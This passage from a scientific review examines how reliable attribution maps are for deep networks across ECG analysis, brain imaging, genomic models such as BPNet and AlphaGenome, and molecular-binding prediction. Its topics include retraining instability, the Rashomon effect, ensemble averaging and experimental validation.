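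The results held for a second convolutional network, DenseNet-121, but the team did not test transformers. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), which also uses UK Biobank scans, found that scores for judging attribution methods often depend significantly on the network's architecture. Two convolutional networks are therefore a narrow basis for ranking the methods. Researchers at the University of Tübingen plan to apply region-specific targets to more architectures in *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a project that runs until the end of 2028.

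Many published maps come from the methods that did badly. In one earlier survey of medical imaging, Siegel and colleagues counted 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its relatives on brain images and five of LRP. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) found about 409 neuroimaging studies that used explanation methods, and say researchers often choose a method without considering its caveats. Grad-CAM remains popular, and Achara and colleagues used it by default in OSCAR, with maps from the final convolutional block. Their comparison between networks can still be informative if Grad-CAM makes similar errors for all of them, but the individual regions it ranks highest are less trustworthy.

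## Electrocardiograms and maps that change when the network is retrained

Even a suitable attribution method describes only the network it is applied to, and retraining the same design can produce a different network. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from several angles, called leads. Each beat begins with a small P wave as the upper chambers activate. A sharp spike called the QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate, then a T wave as they recover. In 2021, *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* described a network that distinguished men's ECGs from women's with over 90 percent accuracy. Maps made with a version of Grad-CAM highlighted the down-slope of the R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex), and the researchers concluded that this slope is a crucial feature for determining sex. A second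 network with different starting weights might have been just as accurate but relied on another part of the beat.

### Two leads that record almost the same signal

Suppose two neighbouring leads record the same signal $z$, each with a little noise of its own, and the quantity to predict is $z$ plus something unpredictable:

$$x_1 = z + e_1, \qquad x_2 = z + e_2, \qquad y = z + u$$

All the parts are independent with mean 0. The variance is 1 for $z$, 0.01 for each $e$ and 0.25 for $u$, so the leads have a correlation of 0.99. One model uses only lead 1 and another averages the two leads. The last three rows of the table describe a recording with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

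| | $f = x_1$ | $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fall in output when lead 1 is set to zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when lead 2 is set to zero | 0 | 0.5 |

The models are almost equally accurate but have different maps. Both maps are faithful, since each score equals the change caused by removing that lead. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models rely on different inputs. Statisticians also call it the Rashomon effect. Redundant voxels cause the same problem in fMRI. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many good ones.

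### How much any good model must rely on a feature

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose to describe all the good models together. They start with the reliance of a single model $f$ on a feature, which compares the model's expected loss before and after the feature's values are swapped between cases:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature swapped}}{\text{expected loss}}$$

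A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that swapping doubles the loss. Next they define the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$, which contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the range of reliance within this set:

$$\text{lower end} = \min\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}, \qquad \text{upper end} = \max\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}$$

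In the class of all weighted averages $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ of the two leads, with $w$ between 0 and 1, every average has a squared error between 0.255 and 0.260, so they all count as good with a tolerance of 0.005.

| Model | Reliance on lead 1 | Reliance on lead 2 | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 1 only | 8.7 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Average of both | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Lead 2 only | 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
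| **Range over all good models** | 1 to 8.7 | 1 to 8.7 | 8.7 to 8.8 |

A good model can do without either lead only if it uses the other. The separate ranges of reliance for the two leads don't show this, because they are also consistent with a good model that uses neither. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records each good model's reliance on all the features together, which shows that models relying less on one lead rely more on the other.

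Every good model in the class must rely substantially on the feature if the lower end of the range is high, and an analyst can discard the feature with little loss of accuracy if the upper end is low. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the COMPAS model, so they studied models that predict its scores well. Assuming that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, they concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

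They left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), which also measures importance across all good models, notes that the set of good models is hard to compute for any non-trivial class of models. Instead, researchers who use deep networks usually retrain the network several times and compare the maps. This samples only the good models that one training procedure tends to find, so it can miss much of the range.

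### Ninety networks for nine diagnoses

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. They reduced each ten-second recording to its median beat, a representative heartbeat that software computes by aligning all the beats. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, they trained ten convolutional networks on the same data with different random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They applied twelve attribution methods to these 90 networks and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

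For most methods, maps from retrained networks had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5, one network's map accounts for only a quarter of the variance in another's. SmoothGrad was the most stable, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM the least, at 0.29. The correlation varied much less by diagnosis than by method, with averages from 0.54 for low QRS voltage to 0.62 for first-degree AV block, a delay between the P wave and the QRS complex.

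Some of the variation may come from ECGs that the networks classified differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) avoids this by comparing two networks' maps only when both predict the same class. Networks this accurate should seldom disagree on most diagnoses, so the same restriction would probably not change the variation much here.

The methods also agreed poorly with one another on the same network and ECG, even though the team smoothed the maps before comparing them. GradientSHAP had a correlation of 0.96 with a noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients, a closely related method, but correlations between unrelated families of methods were uniformly low. The poor agreement arises partly because the methods measure different quantities, as Arends and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the disagreement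 between retrained networks.

The team ran a weight randomization test on one network for atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original maps fell quickly for every method and ended near zero for most of them, but maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even after the team randomized all the weights. If the team used absolute gradients, the default for the plain gradient in their software, the remaining correlation may arise because the size of the gradient follows the shape of the heartbeat. For guided backpropagation, the likely cause is that the method tends to reconstruct the input.

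In a last test, they replaced the highest-scoring 30 percent of each ECG, 1 percent at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus some noise. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad, about 0.65 with the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT SHAP, and near 0.75 with most other methods, but it was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM. Song and colleagues found that such tests can favour smooth maps, which may have helped SmoothGrad. But Grad-CAM's maps are smooth too, so smoothness alone cannot explain the ranking.

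As in the simulated EEG, Grad-CAM was probably limited by the coarse timing of the late layers, since this network halves its time resolution every two layers. The network also combines the leads in its first layer, so Grad-CAM cannot score them separately. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) had earlier ranked Grad-CAM first of eleven methods by a large margin. Two of its three measures were about location, and a coarse map may be good enough to find an abnormal beat in a long recording but too coarse to find the relevant part of a single beat. The finding about men's and women's ECGs concerns one slope of one wave, which requires finer resolution, so it should be repeated with another method and several networks.

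### Stability as a score for attribution methods

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance*, a brain-scan study published in June 2026, treats stability as a way to choose between attribution methods. It applied seven evaluation metrics to eight methods on scans from the UK Biobank and ADNI, and checked the metrics against three kinds of evidence: voxel-based morphometry (a statistical comparison of local tissue volume), associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgments. Only stability across random initializations, which the study calls robustness, consistently tracked all three. Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence.

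Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that the map from training run $k$ consists of a part $g$ that all runs share and a part $n_k$ peculiar to that run:

$$m_k = g + n_k$$

If the peculiar parts are unrelated to $g$, to one another and to a reference map $r$, the correlation $\rho$ between two runs is the share of a map's variance that comes from $g$. A single map's correlation with the reference is then

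$$\mathrm{corr}(m_k, r) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{corr}(g, r) \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

A method with a stability of 0.29 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.54 with any reference map, and a method with a stability of 0.82 can reach at most 0.91. Even a stable method may agree poorly with morphometry.

The study supports using stability as a guide to clinical plausibility, which is different from faithfulness. In the dementia study by Leonardsen and colleagues, even an untrained network's map had a correlation of 0.40 with the reference map. Among the fMRI decoders, the methods that best matched brain maps did worst on the occlusion test.

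Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, had already found that stability across training runs was only weakly related to two common measures of explanation quality, with correlations of 0.4 and −0.3. Both measures examine one network at a time, so they cannot show whether another network would produce a different map.

### What retrained networks have in common

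We can't safely conclude that whatever the attribution maps of all good models share reflects the data, or that whatever varies between them reflects the individual model. Fisher and colleagues try to make a similar distinction with model class reliance, which they want to "reflect the nature of the prediction problem itself".

The main objection is that a map can be stable because it does not depend on the network. An edge filter produces the same output after every retraining, so its stability is exactly 1, higher than SmoothGrad's. Stability is evidence about learning only if the maps also depend on the learned weights.

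One way to combine the two requirements is to repeat the weather-model comparison of Lucatelli and colleagues with several trained networks instead of one. Let each trained map contain a part due to the input and architecture, a part that every trained network learns, and a part peculiar to one run. If an untrained map contains the first part to the same extent, and the parts are uncorrelated, then

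$$\rho_{\text{trained, trained}} - \rho_{\text{trained, untrained}} = \text{share of variance that all trained networks learn}$$

For an edge filter, this difference is $1 - 1 = 0$. If SmoothGrad's maps of trained and untrained ECG networks had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the difference would be $0.82 - 0.3 = 0.52$, so 0.52 of its 0.82 would come from shared learning.

Patterns can also recur across training runs when there is nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models to classify randomly labelled sequences of words or punctuation marks. The models could do no better than chance, yet across ten random seeds the highest attribution scores fell disproportionately on certain positions and symbols. For one of the models, the plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence. All ten versions of each model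 started from the same pretrained weights, which may account for some of the shared patterns. A researcher who checked only whether patterns recurred could have mistaken these for a finding about the text.

Parts of a map that reflect what the networks learned from the labels can still mislead. In the noisy version of Haufe and colleagues' two-channel decoder, the second channel records only heartbeat and noise. Swapping its values between recordings raises the best decoder's error from 1/3 to 7/9, a reliance (the ratio of the two errors) of 2.3. Any linear decoder nearly as good must have nearly the same weights, so every good one relies on this suppressor variable. Retrained networks may also all use the same shortcut, such as a hospital tag that predicts the diagnosis throughout the training data.

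The parts of the map that vary may still reflect real signal in the data. Each of the two leads predicts the outcome almost as well as the pair, so a good model can ignore either one. Keeping only the inputs that every good model uses would discard both leads. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a similar consensus method, which keeps a statement such as "gene A matters more than gene B" only if it holds for every model within a set tolerance. This protects against overinterpreting a single ranking, but when features are redundant it can leave very little to report unless the analyst groups them first.

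Maps can also be stable because the training procedure always produces the same model, even though many others would be good. Watson and colleagues found that explanations from support vector machines trained on handwritten digits were 94 percent consistent, while those from most of the neural networks were below 10 percent. The training problem for a support vector machine has one best solution, so a new random seed should change little. A linear model with a penalty on squared weights would likewise split its weight equally between the two leads every time, even though a model that uses only one lead is about as accurate. A researcher has to change the procedure as well as the seed to find such alternatives. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* argues that the range of settings a team tries during training can determine which genes it reports.

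### Averaging maps over an ensemble

A common response to unstable maps is to train several networks and average their maps. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, for instance, took its relevance maps for brain age from two ensembles. Averaging keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the peculiar part in proportion to the number of networks $K$. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlation between the averages of two separate ensembles is

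$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this formula to the correlations from the ECG study. The last two columns are predictions, not measurements.

| Correlation between single networks | Ensembles of 3 | Ensembles of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (Guided Grad-CAM) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.41 (lower end for most methods) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.65 (upper end for most methods) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
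| 0.82 (SmoothGrad) | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Experiments generally show that ensembling makes maps more consistent. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), gradient maps of single networks trained on German loan applicant data shared, on average, only slightly more than one of their top features. The maps became steadily more alike as the ensembles grew from one network to 20. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) trained a network five times on each of two datasets and found no correlation between the runs' importance scores. Averaging the scores over the epochs (passes through the training data) of each run raised the correlation, and this takes much less computation than training more networks.

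Watson and colleagues found almost no benefit from ensembles with chest X-rays, where the consistency of SHAP maps was 33 percent for single networks and 34 percent for ensembles of three. But they measured consistency by training a classifier to tell which of two models a map came from, with 0 percent meaning that it always could. Two models whose maps differed only by a tiny amount at the same pixel in every image would score 0 percent, although the correlation between their maps would be almost 1. The ensembles' maps may therefore have become more similar while remaining distinguishable.

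What an averaged map describes depends on the method. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \nabla f_k$$

The same holds for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline. For these methods, averaging the networks' maps gives exactly the map of a larger model that averages the networks' outputs. The two maps can differ if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, or if each map explains a network's score before a final non-linear step but the ensemble averages the probabilities after it.

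The average of several networks' maps may not describe any one of the networks. If one network uses only lead 1 and another uses only lead 2, their maps average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly describes the ensemble but neither network. A hospital that uses only the first network should look at that network's own map, because the average assigns half the importance to a lead the network does not use.

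An average also hides how much the networks disagree. Ten networks that all split their weight between the leads have the same average map as five that use lead 1 and five that use lead 2. If half of the networks give a feature a score of +1 and the other half give it −1, the average is zero even though every network depends on the feature. Equally accurate models can give the same feature scores of opposite sign, according to work cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Reporting the spread of the scores at each input alongside their average would reveal the disagreement in both cases.

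Averaging also does not remove anything that the networks' maps have in common. As the parts specific to each network cancel, traces of the input's shape, the architecture or a shortcut make up a larger share of what remains. An averaged map therefore needs the same comparison with untrained networks as a single map does, preferably with an average over several of them.

Retraining on the same people also cannot show whether a pattern is specific to that sample. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends varying both the random seed and the subsample of data, and giving a confidence interval for each feature's importance. Subsamples still come from the same hospitals and scanners, so a separate dataset is a stronger test. Of the 75 neuroimaging studies in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, 62 did not evaluate the robustness of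 their maps. One study that did evaluate it trained the same kind of network on ADNI scans and on a similar in-house collection, and the two attention maps correlated at 0.59.

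## DNA and molecule models whose maps were tested by experiment

In genomics, researchers can test an attribution map by changing a highly ranked DNA base in a living cell and checking whether the cell responds as the model predicted. Retraining a network and checking its maps on new data only involves observing the phenomenon. The ability to intervene makes genomics the strongest case for attribution maps as a source of discovery.

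Much of this work concerns transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one recognises a short pattern of bases called a motif. Each motif also occurs by chance all over the genome, but its protein occupies only some of those copies, so the surrounding sequence probably matters too.

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. They located the proteins with ChIP-nexus, an experiment that pulls out the DNA attached to a protein and trims it back to the protein's edge. They trained BPNet, a convolutional network that takes 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts the ChIP-nexus signal at each base. On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of high signal about as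 well as a repeat of the experiment would. It predicted the total amount of binding less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

### From base scores to motifs

BPNet receives each base as four numbers, a format known as one-hot coding: A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. In-silico mutagenesis scores a base by changing it. For each position $l$ and each alternative base $b$, it records

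$$\Delta_{l,b} = f(x \text{ with } b \text{ at position } l) - f(x)$$

Testing every single-base change in a sequence of 1,000 bases takes 3,000 runs of the model and can miss bases that matter only in combination. For example, if either of two copies of a motif is enough for binding, damaging one copy changes nothing. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) points out that the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. There are about 4.5 million ways to change two bases out of 1,000.

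Avsec and colleagues scored the bases with DeepLIFT. As the baseline, they chose an input of all zeros because it gave the scores that agreed best with in-silico mutagenesis. They then collected the scores into motifs with a program called TF-MoDISco, which works in three steps:

1. Find short stretches whose scores are higher than those from shuffled sequences.
2. Align the stretches and group similar ones.
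3. Average the scores within each group, position by position, and also count how often each base occurs there.

The counts describe the data, while the average scores describe what the model responds to, and the two were very different for 18 of the 51 patterns the program found. In the counts, these patterns were more than 40 bases long, and their occurrences were nearly identical along the whole length. Most came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome, so the bases recur because the copies share an ancestor. The scores were high only in the shorter parts that predict binding, so the map contains information that the counts don't.

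### The spacing of Nanog sites

Retrotransposons also complicate the study of motif spacing. Avsec and colleagues found that 83 percent of the top 1 percent most common distances between pairs of motifs came from one class of retrotransposon. A fixed distance between two motifs can therefore be inherited from a shared ancestral sequence without having a function.

The team used BPNet to run experiments that avoid this problem. They inserted one motif into random sequences and recorded the predicted height of binding, $h_A$. Then they added a second motif at a distance $d$ and recorded the new height, $h_{AB}$. The ratio $h_{AB}/h_A$ measures how much the second motif increases predicted binding. A Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase that of Sox2. A second Nanog motif also increased the predicted binding of Nanog, and this effect rose and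 fell as the distance between the motifs changed.

The period was about 10.5 bases, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The contribution scores on either side of Nanog motifs had the same period, but the base counts and the scores for the other three proteins did not. Nanog motifs in the genome also tended to be separated by multiples of 10.5 bases. This is only partly independent evidence, because BPNet's scores helped decide which motifs to include. The measured Nanog signal was higher, on average, at these distances, which is more convincing evidence.

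The maps fit two explanations for a spacing of whole turns. This spacing puts two motifs on the same side of the helix, where the proteins attached to them could touch. Alternatively, Nanog may prefer the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packages DNA.

### Two edits in living cells

Avsec and colleagues tested some of the predictions with CRISPR, a technique for editing DNA in living cells. They chose a region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart and changed two bases in one motif or the other. They made three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

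| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. Two of them are unsurprising, since a catalogue of known motifs would suggest that a protein binds less well to a damaged one. The prediction that Nanog depends on Sox2, but not the reverse, was riskier. The edits are also causal evidence, because the edited and unedited cells should be nearly identical except at the chosen bases.

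However, the team edited only one region, which it selected because it had both motifs and periodic Nanog binding. The edits destroyed motifs without moving them, so they did not directly test the spacing rule. Inserting five bases between two Nanog motifs would put them on opposite sides of the helix and should weaken binding, while inserting ten or eleven should largely restore it.

Researchers now use these tools routinely. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a standard motif database, includes motifs for 240 transcription factors, extracted from BPNet models with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. Its curators required support from test-tube experiments before accepting a motif. *ChromBPNet* (2025) adapts the approach to predict how open DNA is to proteins, and found 41 to 60 motifs in each of five human cell lines.

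A motif on a map does not show for certain which protein binds there, because related proteins recognise similar motifs. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) used ChromBPNet to find high-scoring motifs in a stretch of DNA that regulates an immune gene, and cautions for this reason that its guesses about the proteins still need to be tested by experiment.

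A blank area in an attribution map can also result from a limitation of the model. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compared DeepLIFT maps from two networks trained on immune-cell data at different resolutions. In 1,082 sequences, the finer network's maps showed clear motifs that the coarser network's maps showed only partly or not at all. The researchers had picked sequences that the finer network predicted better, so the typical difference between the maps is probably smaller.

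### AlphaGenome and the effects of variants

BPNet covers 1,000 bases and four proteins. AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes a million bases and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements, including gene activity, the openness of DNA and protein binding. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) predicted a genetic variant's effects by running the model on the sequence with and without the variant and comparing the outputs. For a single-base variant, this is one step of in-silico mutagenesis. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effect prediction.

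AlphaGenome predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. For 17,675 variants linked to gene activity, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, but ignoring the signs lowered it to 0.10. If half of the effects are positive, a model that always got the direction right and guessed the size at random would reach 0.75, so direction alone could produce the 0.50. The predicted directions are still useful. At a threshold where 90 percent of them were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41 percent of the variants, compared with 19 percent for an earlier model, Borzoi.

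Saturation mutagenesis is a laboratory counterpart of in-silico mutagenesis. Researchers make the possible single-base changes in a short regulatory sequence, attach each version to a reporter gene and measure its activity. AlphaGenome's predicted changes in the openness of DNA had an average correlation of 0.57 with these measurements, similar to earlier models. A regression that combined several of its outputs reached 0.65. These results directly support base-by-base maps, although much of the variation remains unexplained and the experiments test short sequences outside their usual surroundings.

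In some leukaemias, a small insertion switches on the cancer gene *TAL1*, 7.5 kilobases away. In-silico mutagenesis of the normal sequence found no base within 40 positions of the insertion site that affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. With the insertion, the map highlighted a motif for the protein MYB, in agreement with earlier experiments. It also highlighted a second motif, resembling those of the ETS family of proteins. The role of this second motif is unknown, so editing it in cells would be a real test of the map.

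Avsec and colleagues say that AlphaGenome still has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100 kilobases from a gene and with differences between tissues. They had not tested it on personal genomes, in which many variants act together. Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026), in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, name complex variants as another limitation and call for rigorous tests against experiments that disrupt distant DNA. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* has since examined personal genomes and, as its title indicates, found that prediction improved but important limitations remain.

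In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated large genomic models and found that differences between parts of the genome inflate the models' apparent accuracy on variant benchmarks. Harmful variants are more common in some parts than in others, so a model can raise its score by recognising the kind of region without judging the variant itself.

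### Gradients that point away from real sequences

Gradient maps of DNA have a problem that in-silico mutagenesis avoids. In a real sequence, the four numbers at each position always add up to 1. The training data contain nothing else, so a network's behaviour for other inputs is unconstrained. Take any network $f$, choose a position, and define

$$g(x) = f(x) + k\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the two networks make identical predictions and no test of accuracy on real sequences could distinguish them. But all four gradients at that position are larger by $k$ in $g$.

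Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Suppose $f$ has gradients of $(0.3, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ at one position and $k = 5$. Then $g$ has gradients of $(5.3, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9)$. If the sequence has an A there, an uncorrected map scores it 5.3, even though replacing it with another base would change the output by only about 0.4. The correction turns the gradients of $g$ back into those of $f$.

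The team measured the angle between each gradient and the plane on which the four numbers add up to 1, to see how common the problem is. The last column of the table gives the share expected if gradients pointed in random directions in four dimensions.

| Angle greater than | Share of positions in trained networks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

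The team describes the learned functions as largely aligned with real sequences, but large angles were nearly as common as expected by chance, and the largest angles were sometimes more common than that.

They tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences with planted motifs, training each of four network designs 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs on three measures of similarity, for plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a related method. For real binding data the correct map was not known, so they used the average map of 50 networks instead. This is a weaker test because the unconstrained component differs between networks and tends to cancel in the average, so removing it should bring a single map closer to the average even if the rest of the map is wrong.

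The correction takes one line of code, and Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it to gradient maps, though it does not remove other kinds of noise. In-silico mutagenesis needs no correction because it compares only real sequences. BPNet's all-zero reference for DeepLIFT is not a real sequence, so the team's comparison with in-silico mutagenesis is an important check.

### Planted rules in molecules

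*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) shows that a map can differ badly from the truth even when the model is almost perfectly accurate. The researchers invented 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to a protein, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl". They labelled real, drug-like molecules by these rules and balanced each dataset so that every combination of the fragments in the rule was equally common. They then trained two kinds of network and scored the atoms with Integrated Gradients.

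They graded each map by its attribution AUC. For required fragments, this is the chance that an atom in the fragment ranks above an atom elsewhere in the molecule. A random map would score 0.5. The table gives results for one of the networks, a graph convolution model. The last row comes from a separate dataset, described below.

| Rule | Accuracy on held-out molecules (AUC) | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
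| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Hypothesis for ADRB2 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

A low attribution AUC could mean that the map is wrong or that the network learned the wrong rule. To find out, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at atoms that had unexpectedly high scores. For one molecule that satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, the network predicted a 97 percent chance of binding. After a small edit that left all three fragments in place, the predicted chance fell to 20 percent. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

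The networks had therefore not learned the rules. Chemists do not choose molecules to test at random, so some fragments tend to occur together. A network can then use one fragment as a stand-in for another, a shortcut similar to those learned from medical scans. Held-out molecules from the same collection have the same bias, so testing on them cannot reveal it.

The edits are weaker evidence that the maps identified the faults precisely. McCloskey and colleagues did not compare these edits with edits at low-scoring atoms, or report whether similar edits also fooled the networks with good maps. Some of the decline for complicated rules may come from the grading. A molecule with a fluoride but no carbonyl does not bind, so even a perfect network might not give the fluoride a positive score.

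For the last row of the table, they took molecules from a collection for ADRB2, a receptor for adrenaline, and labelled them by the hypothesis that it recognises a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. The network was perfectly accurate on held-out molecules, but its maps consistently highlighted only the amine. When the team altered a molecule so that it broke the rule, the predicted chance of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. They recommend running this test before interpreting a real dataset. If a network cannot recover a hypothesis that is true by construction, its maps for the real labels are poor evidence about that hypothesis.

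Later work confirms the problem with the data. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023), several studies found that networks meant to assess the fit between a molecule and a protein often identify binders from the molecule alone. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Four attribution methods often picked overlapping sets of atoms, and those atoms tended to touch the protein. But three of the methods are closely related, and the contacts are weaker evidence if most of a drug's atoms touch the protein anyway.

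### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Several features of DNA make attribution maps easier to test. Replacing one base with another always gives a valid sequence, whereas blanking out part of a scan leaves a hole in the input, and removing an atom can leave a chemically invalid molecule. Researchers can then make the same base change in a cell, but nobody can alter a single voxel of a person's brain to match an edited scan. The direction of cause and effect is also clearer, because a protein that binds to DNA does not normally change the sequence, while a disease does change the brain that the scanner measures. Evolution does not assign sequences at random, though, as the retrotransposons show, so an association still needs an experiment to support it.

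In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan gives a general account of why such evidence matters. She argues that our understanding of a phenomenon is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not by the model's opacity. She starts from Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which pieces move until at least 30 percent of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but only studies of real neighbourhoods can show whether it did arise that way.

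Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts diseases from medical records, and partly relies on proxies such as a doctor's decision to order a test. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also used grooming and photographic conventions, which are unrelated to that theory. Sullivan thinks saliency maps reveal enough about a model to rule out obvious proxies, and that the rest of the work is empirical.

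The molecule experiments suggest that opacity matters more than Sullivan allows. The link between the fragments and the labels was certain, because McCloskey and colleagues had written the rules, yet the networks relied on something else. Sullivan could reply that the link has to connect the phenomenon to whatever the model depends on, but then someone has to find out what that is. Good background knowledge about skin moles, for example, does not show which part of a photograph a network uses.

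In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) responds to Sullivan by treating machine-learning models as what philosophers call phenomenological models, which capture regularities without representing the mechanism behind them. On this view, the 10.5-base rhythm in Nanog binding could count as a finding before anyone knows whether nucleosomes or contact between proteins causes it.
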